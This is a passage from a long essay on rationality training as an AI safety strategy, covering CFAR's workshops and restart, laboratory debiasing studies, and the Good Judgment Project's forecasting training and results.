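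The comparison can't show whether the workshops increased the risk. Salamon didn't say how many people were waiting at any time or how long they waited, and the difference between two cases and one could easily be chance. She would also have missed any episode that nobody reported to her. A critic in the same discussion was troubled that a course in telling what is real could ever end in psychosis. Salamon replied that people who run meditation retreats and other intense workshops sometimes see the same thing.

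The most telling complaint about the workshops as an AI safety strategy came from a man who had loved the one he attended about ten years earlier. He wrote that it had finally got him to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, which he later concluded was a bad thing. He suspected that most ways of making people more effective mainly speed up the AI researchers who worry least about the danger. This is only one career, but it shows how training can make someone more effective and still make the problem worse.

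CFAR's defenders point to how it helped most participants. Salamon listed friendships, new businesses, and alumni who said they had learned to notice and change their habits. Many guests told her they had made friends at a workshop for the first time since leaving college ten or more years earlier. Two former instructors, Lauren Lee and Adam Scholl, publicly welcomed the return of the workshops.

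CFAR's defenders also credit it with building up AI safety as a field. According to Salamon, some workshop guests moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at MIRI, and others helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. One reader argued in 2016 that the institute could hold its influential conference on AI safety only because CFAR had inspired many of the institute's volunteers and its leaders had attended workshops. Elon Musk met leading AI researchers at that conference and pledged $10 million for AI safety. If this is right, CFAR had a considerable effect on the field, though mainly by bringing people together. Social events for the same guests might have had much of the same effect.

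### The restart

CFAR's return in 2025 began with a small workshop. In *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*, Kingsley (2025) recalls that he offered to teach some rationality classes at a summer camp that was looking for sessions. Other instructors joined him, and the offer grew into the workshop. CFAR then announced two full-length pilots, one in California in November 2025 and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

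The new CFAR does not aim to recruit people to AI safety, persuade them to support better AI policy, or otherwise change how AI turns out. Salamon has also stopped asking staff and guests to make sacrifices on the grounds that they might help with AI in the long run. She wants people to try a technique because it makes sense to them, and to keep using it only if they can see that it helps them. One of her reasons is that people who get used to following strange instructions for the sake of a distant benefit are easy for cult leaders to exploit.

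About two-thirds of the classes are old, and the newer third is meant to help guests rely on their own judgment. At the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing. They took turns of about ten minutes working on whatever they liked, while a partner helped as they directed. Guests rated it above every other activity. All the instructors now work part-time so that they can consider closing CFAR without fearing for their income. Salamon still likes Focusing but no longer likes internal double crux.

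These changes remove the incentive to produce recruits, but there is still no outside test. CFAR relied on much the same evidence in its first decade, a guest's sense that a technique is doing him good, and Bob would have given his session a good report for most of a year. Salamon knows that guests need more contact with things that can prove them wrong, and she asked readers for ideas. One offered to run data puzzles with known answers during the workshops. She liked the idea but worried that laptops would spoil the atmosphere of a retreat. Another proposed that CFAR and similar groups put the same test questions to one another's participants, with people from ordinary social meetups as a control. This would take few resources and would at least show whether CFAR's guests reason better than the control group, though not whether they already did before the workshop.

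Sabien objected more to the people behind the restart than to the plan. In June 2022 he had written to at least one of them, urging them to leave any such project to others, and got no answer. He argued that it is wise to expect another failure from a group that has failed at something repeatedly, in a new way each time. He also gave little weight to assurances of reform from people who admitted they had been somewhat manipulative. Salamon answered that it had taken her five years to restart, that she had first tried her new approach on smaller groups, and that she called the workshops pilots because she might still give up.

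Money is a more immediate threat. At the end of 2025, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and hoped to raise between $125,000 and $200,000. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. CFAR later reported that it had missed its fundraising goal. Salamon had planned about four workshops for 2026, but after the one in January, CFAR scheduled the next for 30 September to 4 October. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) invites applications for another in March 2027. If CFAR can't cover its costs under the new approach, Salamon intends to close it rather than go back to raising money as a recruiter for AI safety.

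## Debiasing experiments in laboratories and classrooms

When CFAR ran its first workshops, psychologists had already spent more than thirty years testing ways to reduce bias. They usually had a comparison group and questions with right answers, both of which CFAR lacked. Their early results were discouraging. *Debiasing* (Fischhoff, 1982) reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have seen it coming. *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman, 2009) summarised Fischhoff's findings. Warning people about a possible bias, telling them its direction, or giving them a small amount of feedback achieved very little. Long training with personal feedback and coaching worked better, but the improvements were only moderate.

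*A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people were overconfident almost throughout, even after a warning that the tasks were hard. This makes sense, because people can't learn from such a warning which of their answers are wrong.

A method that improves calibration may still teach very little. Suppose a class answers 100 quiz questions, claims to be 90% sure of every answer and gets 70 right. The teacher explains that people are overconfident. On the next quiz, the students say 70% every time and again get 70 right. Their calibration is now perfect and their Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.21, but they are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If a later quiz is easier and they get 95 right, they will be underconfident if they still say 70%. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected in *Categorical Confidence*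 that the few successful methods had worked this way, by hinting at how people should adjust their stated confidence.

### Motivation, training or a different task

Larrick (2004), in *Debiasing*, divided remedies for bias into motivational, cognitive and technological ones. Motivational methods give people a reason to try harder, such as a cash prize or having to justify a decision to others. He concluded that these do little unless people already have the skill they need, because a prize can make a student check her sum again but won't teach her a rule she never learned. Cognitive methods teach the rule, and technological methods change the task or give people a tool for it.

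One way to change the task is to relabel fuel economy. American drivers compare cars in miles per gallon, and many assume that going from 34 to 50 saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. Over 10,000 miles, the first change saves about 94 gallons (294 − 200) and the second saves 125 (625 − 500). If the label gives gallons per 100 miles instead, drivers can see which change saves more without training. Another technological method is to replace a person's judgment with a simple formula that adds up the relevant facts. Milkman and colleagues report that such formulas predict better than experts in many fields.

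Changing the task often works well, but someone has to know what a good answer looks like. The person who redesigns the fuel label knows how to calculate fuel use, and building a formula requires a record of past cases and their outcomes. Nobody has such a record for machines more capable than people. People worried about AI therefore have a reason to prefer training, despite its weaker results, because a trained person might at least carry the skill to a new problem.

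Changes to the task can also fail outside the laboratory. In a statistics class, Kaplan and Du tried to repeat earlier findings about a type of probability problem. The earlier research had suggested that changing the format of the question would help, but the change had no detectable effect on the students.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

The best early evidence for training came from Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. They taught people the law of large numbers, which is that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble its population. In their first experiment, 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey wrote answers to 15 everyday problems where the law applied. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played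 them for years is wrong about which is the better bet.

The researchers randomly assigned small groups to different kinds of training. Some people read about the law of large numbers and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25. Others studied three worked examples, and a third set did both in a session of about 25 minutes. An answer counted as statistical if it used an idea such as chance or sample size, and as good if it used the idea correctly.

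| Training | Statistical answers | Share of those that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition of the law | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The definition alone hardly helped, so the gain didn't come from reminding people of something they already knew. The worked examples dealt only with things people can measure, such as results in sport, but they helped just as much with problems about slot machines or choosing a college. A second experiment with 166 undergraduates varied the subject of the examples and again found that people did no better on the kind of problem they had trained on than on other kinds. The training did lead some people to overuse the law. On three problems where sample size wasn't the real issue, about 16% of trained people complained that the sample was too small,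 compared with about 10% of untrained people.

These tests came straight after the lesson, and trained people read in the instructions that the law might help. Fong and colleagues therefore ran a disguised test on 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. An interviewer telephoned half of them in the first week of term and the other half in the last week, for what she said was a survey about sport. She asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that a player wins the award after an exceptional year, and his next year is likely to be closer to his normal standard. The share who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about batting averages it rose from 50% to 70%, but on two other questions the course made no difference, and the researchers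 couldn't explain why.

This is good evidence of transfer, because nothing about the call suggested a statistics test. A comparison group of students who had spent the term on a different subject would have made it stronger. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, partly addresses this by comparing graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not, so extra years at university can't fully explain the improvement.

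Fong and colleagues avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training. They warned that short lessons may help only on problems where some untrained people already think of the right idea.

Experts' skill in judgment can transfer unevenly. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous) reports that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence in their own work, where they regularly learn whether they were right. But weather forecasters are overconfident about general knowledge, according to *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). The paper also cites a study in which doctors, like untrained patients, changed their preferred treatment depending on whether they saw survival rates or death rates. Years of accurate judgment in one field may therefore be a poor guide to how well a person judges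 AI.

### A detective game and a racing team

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single short session could have a lasting effect. A US intelligence research agency funded their two experiments, which covered six biases that affect analysts. One was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to interpret evidence to fit that belief. Participants either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and how to counter them, but the game also led players to commit the errors, gave them feedback on how biased they had been and included practice problems.

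The researchers tested everyone before the session, immediately after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. The games reduced bias by at least 32% at first and by at least 24% at the later test. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the sessions hadn't taught. These figures are changes from people's scores before the session, so practice with the tests may explain some of the improvement. The games probably did better because they included feedback and practice, as Fischhoff's review would suggest, but they also took twice as long.

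Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the effect would carry over to a decision that people didn't know was a test. They offered one of the games to graduate business students at HEC Paris, and all but two of the 318 signed up. In a separate class with different teachers, the students also worked on a business case in which each of them ran a motor racing team and had to choose whether to race or accept a large, certain financial loss by withdrawing. The story made racing look attractive, but the data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. To see this, students had to compare a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without them.

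Students played the game either before or after they got the case, depending on the session they had booked. The researchers dropped 26 who might have known the case, which left 290. Of the 108 who hadn't yet played, 72.2% chose to race rather than withdraw, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. According to the abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but these shares give a reduction of 13 percentage points, or about 19% of the untrained rate.

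Students who booked early may have been better decision-makers to begin with, and the trained students scored higher on a short test of whether people question an obvious but wrong answer. The difference in case decisions remained when the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, where 48.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of untrained ones. This makes a selection effect less likely, though assigning students by lottery would have been simpler and more convincing.

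The study provides less evidence about how long the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had played more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, 9 points below the untrained rate, but chance alone would typically move the gap between groups of this size by nearly 8 points. The researchers found no significant difference between these students and those who had trained 11 days before the case, but this does not establish that the effect had lasted.

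Few other researchers have tested transfer of this kind. In their review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet looked for studies that retested people after at least two weeks or on different tasks in a different setting. They found only 12 adequate studies, only one of which examined transfer. In most of the 12, training with games still had an effect, but the reviewers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to expect training to make real-life decisions much better.

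Some of the older findings may not be reliable either. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* (2011), a post that introduced this research to a wider readership, has carried a note since 2021 that some of the studies it describes may have used poor methods.

### Considering the opposite

One of the simplest rules psychologists have taught is to consider the opposite, which means asking why a conclusion might be wrong before settling on it. It suits problems like the racing case. Suppose the owner of a delivery firm believes cold weather doesn't affect his vans. A freezing night is coming, and he has to decide whether to hire a spare van. He looks up his seven breakdowns and finds four on freezing mornings and three on mild ones. Breakdowns seem to happen in any weather, so he feels he was right.

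1. He supposes the opposite, that cold weather does cause breakdowns.
2. He asks what he would then expect to see. Freezing mornings without a breakdown should be rare.
3. He realises that he has looked only at mornings when a van broke down, so he gets the records for the other days.
4. He finds 28 mornings without a breakdown, of which one was freezing and 27 were mild.
5. He works out the rates. Vans broke down on four of five freezing mornings, or 80%, and on three of 30 mild ones, or 10%. He hires the spare van.

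Five freezing mornings is a small sample, so the true rate could be well below 80%. But the rule led him to the relevant records, which a general instruction to be careful might not have done.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people questions with two possible answers. Writing a reason against the answer they had chosen made people's confidence more accurate, but writing a reason for it did not. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies about whether it deters murder. Telling readers to be fair and unbiased didn't stop them from favouring the research that agreed with them. Asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced the bias.

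The rule can backfire if people have to think of too many reasons. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and became more convinced that the event had been inevitable. Someone who struggles to think of ten ways AI could cause a disaster might similarly conclude that a disaster is unlikely, even though the exercise mainly showed that thinking of ten is hard.

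### Do better reasoners just defend their side better?

The political science that Yudkowsky cited in 2008 suggested that knowledge can give people more ways to dismiss arguments they dislike. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) found a striking example in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers, and gave them invented results to interpret. One version was about a skin cream:

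| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants saw only the four counts. The largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective, but patients who used it were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. People with higher numeracy did better on this problem. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had gone up or down. In half the versions, the researchers swapped the column headings so the right answer favoured the other side.

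People were more likely to solve the gun problem when the right answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and about 45 among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people accepted the obvious reading when they liked it, and did the harder calculation only when they didn't.

Later work casts doubt on this. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and found no clear support for the claim that numeracy widens the gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. Kahan and colleagues also measured a skill people already had and didn't train anyone, so even a solid result would not have shown that lessons make partisans worse. But if numeracy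 makes no difference to political bias, lessons in statistics won't cure it either. Lord and colleagues' question about the opposite result is more promising because it deals directly with the double standard.

Training may also leave people unaware of their own errors. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think of oneself as less biased than other people. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several classic biases to students (482 in the first of two studies) and asked them to rate how prone they and others were to each one. The students generally rated others as more prone, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

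The researchers also gave the students problems that tend to produce these biases. Students without a blind spot did no better on them, which suggests that able students who think they are less biased than most are not simply right. Knowing that one is as fallible as everyone else doesn't seem to prevent the errors, but it may help in other ways. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti and colleagues, 2015) found that people with a large blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and benefited less from training against a different bias.

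In the HEC Paris study, students who had played the game showed a smaller blind spot on a questionnaire, scoring 0.88 compared with 1.27 for those who hadn't. But the game may also have taught them which answers to give, as CFAR's training may have done for its surveys. The racing decision is better evidence because students had no such hint about what to choose.

### From these experiments to AI

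Of the five claims the AI safety strategy depends on, these experiments best support the claim that training can improve reasoning. The most successful courses gave people a specific method, practice and feedback, and an essay on biases can't provide all of that alone. The experiments also give some evidence that skills transfer to other subjects, since people applied a rule from a statistics course to baseball, and people who had played a detective game did better on a racing case.

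In each of those tests, however, people had access to the information they needed to answer well. A student who compared the two graphs could see that the engine would probably fail, but someone deciding whether it is safe to train a more capable AI system has no such data to compare. Considering the opposite can prompt her to ask what evidence of danger would look like, but it can't supply that evidence. Her decision may also be the kind of problem that Fong and colleagues left out, where hardly anyone has the right idea without training.

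The participants were mostly students and members of the public, and nobody followed them into jobs where they made decisions about AI. The experiments therefore don't show whether training would reach the right people in time, or whether their better judgment would make a catastrophe less likely. Forecasting tournaments come closer to the judgment needed for decisions about AI, because forecasters have to estimate what will happen before anyone knows. The Good Judgment Project, which ran such forecasts, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to training in probability.

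## The Good Judgment Project's forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project was a research group led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. The services had good reason to want better forecasts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they had stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, a judgment that a commission later called "dead wrong" (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*).

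Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project won, and it also used its volunteers to test whether a short course makes people better forecasters.

### How the tournament worked

Each year the volunteers chose questions from a pool of 100 to 150 that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and another was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Others were about bond yields, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed.

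The project used the older Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and counted a forecast for every day until the forecaster changed it. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance for 60 days and 90% for the next 30, and then it happens. She scores 0.98 per day for the first 60 days and 0.02 per day for the last 30, for an average of 0.66. Daily scoring rewards people for being right early. Because volunteers chose their own questions, the researchers compared each person's score with others' scores on the same question.

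*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups, which combined three kinds of training with three ways of working. Volunteers got training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or joined a team of up to 25 that discussed the questions on a website. Because the assignment was random, better forecasters could not select themselves into particular groups. Everyone who answered enough questions received $150, regardless of accuracy.

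### The rules

The probability course took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It included questions to check understanding, and participants could return to it during the season. By the third year it had ten rules, which the project summarised with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW.

C stands for comparison classes. A forecaster starts by asking how often events of this kind happen, which gives a base rate. Chang and colleagues use Iraq in 2003 as an example. About 8 of 194 countries (4%) then had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the rate to about 13%, and looking only at the Middle East raises it to about 17%. They argue that rates this low should have made analysts pause before being nearly certain. But the base rate depends on the class chosen. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class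 of countries with that history would have given a much higher rate.

H stands for hunting for the right information. A originally stood for averaging. If one estimate is 10 points too high and another is 6 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high, so combining models, polls and expert opinions helps. In the later version, A stood for adjusting a forecast when new evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is. M stands for using mathematical and statistical models where they exist.

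P first stood for predictable biases, such as overconfidence and ignoring base rates, and later for post-mortems, in which forecasters review a closed question to work out what they got right or wrong. S stood for choosing questions they were well placed to answer and, in the fourth year, for deciding how much effort each question deserved. The four letters of KNOW are about politics: who holds power and what they want, how institutions usually behave, what people with other perspectives think, and which accidents could change the outcome.

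### One question from start to finish

A question that opened on 1 September 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by 31 December. Mellers and colleagues give the base rate, but the other two estimates below are invented.

1. The forecaster looks for a comparison class. Deadly clashes had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, so she starts at 20%.
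2. She looks for other estimates. Counting only recent years gives 28%, and a specialist on the region says 12%. The average of all three is 20%, so she stays there.
3. She lowers her forecast as quiet weeks pass. If the danger is constant, the chance of a death in the last d of the 122 days is 1 − 0.8^(d/122). On 1 November, with half the time left, this is about 11%.
4. She checks the news for anything that would make a death more likely, such as a collision between patrol boats. She finds nothing, and by 10 December she is at 4%.

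The project's best forecasters did much the same, starting near 20% and gradually lowering their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

A forecaster who followed these steps would have scored about 1.55. Trained teams averaged 1.44, while untrained people working alone did slightly better, with 1.31. In her post-mortem, the forecaster has to work out whether she made a mistake or was unlucky. If her comparison class left out fights between fishermen and coast guards, she can include them next time. If the class was sound, she shouldn't change her method because of one result. If 20 out of 100 questions like this ended in a deadly clash, someone who always said 20% would average 0.32, compared with 0.50 for someone who always said 50%.

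### The results, year by year

Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years and found that training improved accuracy in both. Chang and colleagues followed the people who forecast individually through all four years:

| Year and training | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement | Equivalent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 54% and 56% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% | 54% and 56% |
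| 2, combined course | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 56% and 59% |
| 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 59% and 60% |
| 4, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 56% and 58% |

The last column shows how large the gain is. Someone who always gives probability q to the outcome that happens scores 2(1 − q)², so the untrained forecasters' score of 0.42 corresponds to a probability of 54%, and the trained forecasters' 0.38 to 56%. Real forecasts vary much more, but the average advantage is one to three percentage points. That is a small gain, but the training took only an hour. Scores improved more as questions neared their end. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last, an improvement about three times the gain from the probability course.

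Training also made people less overconfident. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved calibration and resolution (giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't). Even so, when forecasters gave a probability of 100% in the first fifth of a question's duration, they were right only about 70% of the time.

The untrained groups took no course, so some of the benefit might come from spending 45 minutes thinking about forecasting rather than from the lesson's content. The scenario course, which resembled training that intelligence analysts already received, is a partial check on this. It worked as well as the probability course in Chang and colleagues' data, but Mellers and colleagues, who had many more people because they included the teams, found that probability training worked better. The scenario course also covered biases and the rules of probability, so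 these comparisons don't show how a course without those would have done.

Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year. Trained people answered fewer questions in the first year, so this rule may have excluded more of them than untrained people. If those who lost interest were also worse forecasters, excluding them would make the training look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone and still found a benefit, so the exclusions can't explain the whole effect.

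The results for newcomers are weaker. From the second year on, many forecasters were veterans who had chosen to come back, and the project had moved the best of them into separate teams. People who joined in a given year therefore offer a cleaner comparison. Among them, training improved scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in years two, three and four. None of these gains was statistically significant by itself, but the groups were small, with 44 to 119 people in each. When Chang and colleagues' three results are pooled, a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if training did nothing.

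### Teams, practice and superforecasters

Working in a team helped more than training did. The table shows the average scores Mellers and colleagues reported for the middle two weeks of questions in the second year, converted into a single forecast in the same way.

| Group | Score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.39 | 56% |
| Trained, alone | 0.36 | 58% |
| Untrained teams | 0.32 | 60% |
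| Trained teams | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 69% |

The project assigned people to teams at random, so teamwork very probably caused the improvement. Members shared news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised each other's reasoning. The teams also got extra instruction in how to do this well, so the result doesn't show that group discussion helps without that instruction. In the first year, people who saw only the spread of others' forecasts did better than those who saw no one else's forecasts, but worse than teams.

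The effect of practice is harder to measure because the project didn't assign people to practise. Those who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but they may have been keener or had better information. Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. Untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39 in the second year, and the veterans did worse in the third. Trained people revised their forecasts more often, which may be one way the course helped, but Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit from training after adjusting for when people forecast and how often they updated.

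Superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of the project's forecasters. After the first year, the project put the five best people from each of its 12 groups, 60 in all, into five elite teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the next year, which they should have done if the forecasters had merely been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same for two years in a row.

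The table can't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from ability, because they also had excellent teammates and a title to live up to. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. To separate these causes, the project would have had to leave a randomly chosen half of the top 60 in their old groups. For someone staffing an AI safety project, choosing people by their past scores looks more effective than training everyone, but it requires a year of scored forecasts.

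### Why the training worked

The project designed the course to reduce bias, but *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) later concluded that it had worked almost entirely by reducing noise. The paper illustrates the difference with a forecaster predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%, which gives an expected score of about 0.19 on the newer Brier scale, where 1 is worst.

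- Information is relevant evidence. If she sees the first toss, she says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and her expected score improves to about 0.13.
- Bias is error in a consistent direction. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she always says 36%, and her score worsens to 0.20.
- Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. If she sees a toss of some other coin and mistakes it for the first toss, she says 0% or 50% at random. Her forecasts still average 25%, but her score worsens to 0.25.

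Nobody can tell bias from noise in a single forecast, because a forecast that is 20 points too high looks the same either way. Satopää and colleagues compared groups of forecasters across many questions instead. If a group's forecasts of change are too high on average, that is bias. If they vary in ways that don't track what happens, that is noise. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each part contributed to the improvement in accuracy 30 days before a question resolved. The figures are percentages of the comparison group's Brier score:

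| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The researchers suspect that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. A forecast of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1. Someone who has never thought about this may use either number to mean "very likely". Starting from a base rate also makes forecasts vary less from person to person, because two people who both begin at 20% are less likely to end up at 5% and 70%.

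Base rates could have helped these forecasters a great deal. The status quo changed in only about 19% of cases, and most groups overestimated the chance of change. Answering 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than people working alone, who scored 0.21 without training and 0.19 with it. They could not have known the exact rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that much of the difference between their forecasts and the base rate was noise.

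Chang and colleagues found something similar when they asked trained forecasters in the fourth year to tick the rules they had used in each explanation. Comparison classes were the only rule associated with significantly better accuracy. But forecasters may have cited them mainly on questions that had an obvious comparison class, and such questions could be easier. Post-mortems were associated with worse scores, probably because people mostly do them after a bad forecast. The political rules showed no benefit overall.

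The finding about noise depends partly on definitions. Satopää and colleagues count only a consistent lean towards or against change as bias. They count overconfidence as noise, because random errors push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Psychologists usually call overconfidence a bias, and by that definition the course did reduce bias, as Mellers and colleagues found. The model used by Satopää and colleagues relies on simplifying assumptions, such as treating everyone in a group as interchangeable, though it performed well on simulated data.

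On either definition, people who worked alone gained no information from the course. This is unsurprising, since a lesson on base rates doesn't teach people about events in the South China Sea. But it limits how much the course could improve forecasts of AI risk, where forecasters disagree partly because they lack evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet. Averaging many people's forecasts also removes noise, so a group that already does this would probably gain less from training each member.

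### Later tests, and how far the result applies

A later IARPA competition tested whether a tool could make forecasters more accurate. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 547 people to see past data about a question, to see that data plus a statistical model's forecast where one existed, or to adjust the model themselves. Skilled forecasters with access to the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only past data. Because this comparison tested a tool rather than training, it doesn't replicate the training result.

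In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations of Good Judgment Project forecasts on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. People whose explanations scored well tended to forecast well, with a correlation of 0.51. The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than the very best ones. Human readers did worse than the model, partly because they favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Judging a course by how thoughtful its graduates sound, as CFAR's staff often had to, may therefore be misleading.

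The training still has better evidence behind it than any other course in this history. The researchers randomly assigned people to take it, repeated the test over four years and scored their forecasts of real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The questions covered many subjects that the course never mentioned, so the result is evidence that people could apply what they learned to new subjects.

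*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) repeats a more famous claim about the project, that its forecasts were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Even if this is right, it doesn't show what an hour's course achieves, because the project's winning forecasts combined training with teamwork and a statistical method that gave some people's forecasts more weight.

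Volunteers needed a degree to enter, about two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and they took around two hours of tests before starting. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes its participants as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence about teaching the general public, but AI researchers and officials probably resemble these volunteers more than most people do.

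Besides providing the lessons, the organisers ran the website, showed people their scores and rankings, paid them for taking part and revised the lessons each year. A ministry or AI company that gave its staff the same lessons but never scored their forecasts might benefit less.

The kind of question the project asked is a more serious limit on its use for AI safety. Most questions closed within months, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, and for many questions they could consult a record of similar events. In *Superforecasting* (2016), Schoemaker and Tetlock advise companies not to spend effort on predictions that seem impossible to make. The method suits a question such as whether an AI company will release a model by June, but there is no base rate for estimating the chance that AI will eventually kill everyone.

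Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose causes include AI safety, called Chang and colleagues' study "especially compelling" in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. It also commissioned a calibration game to train its own staff. The research had therefore reached people who decide which AI safety work to fund. However, a calibration game teaches only part of what the course covered, and better-calibrated staff would not necessarily choose better grants.

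## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how good forecasters judged AI risk

The Good Judgment Project's short-run questions could not show how skilled forecasters would judge a danger decades away. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and paid participants both to forecast well and to persuade one another.

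People who taught rationality to help AI safety expected those with good judgment to take AI risk seriously once they examined it closely. The tournament is a rare test of this expectation, because it gave people with proven judgment four months to consider the arguments.

### Four rounds and two kinds of prize

In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for volunteers who would write explanations good enough to change other people's views in the right direction. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how the rounds worked:

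1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. Each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and they argued and revised again.
4. The merged teams saw what other teams had forecast and why, and made their last revisions.

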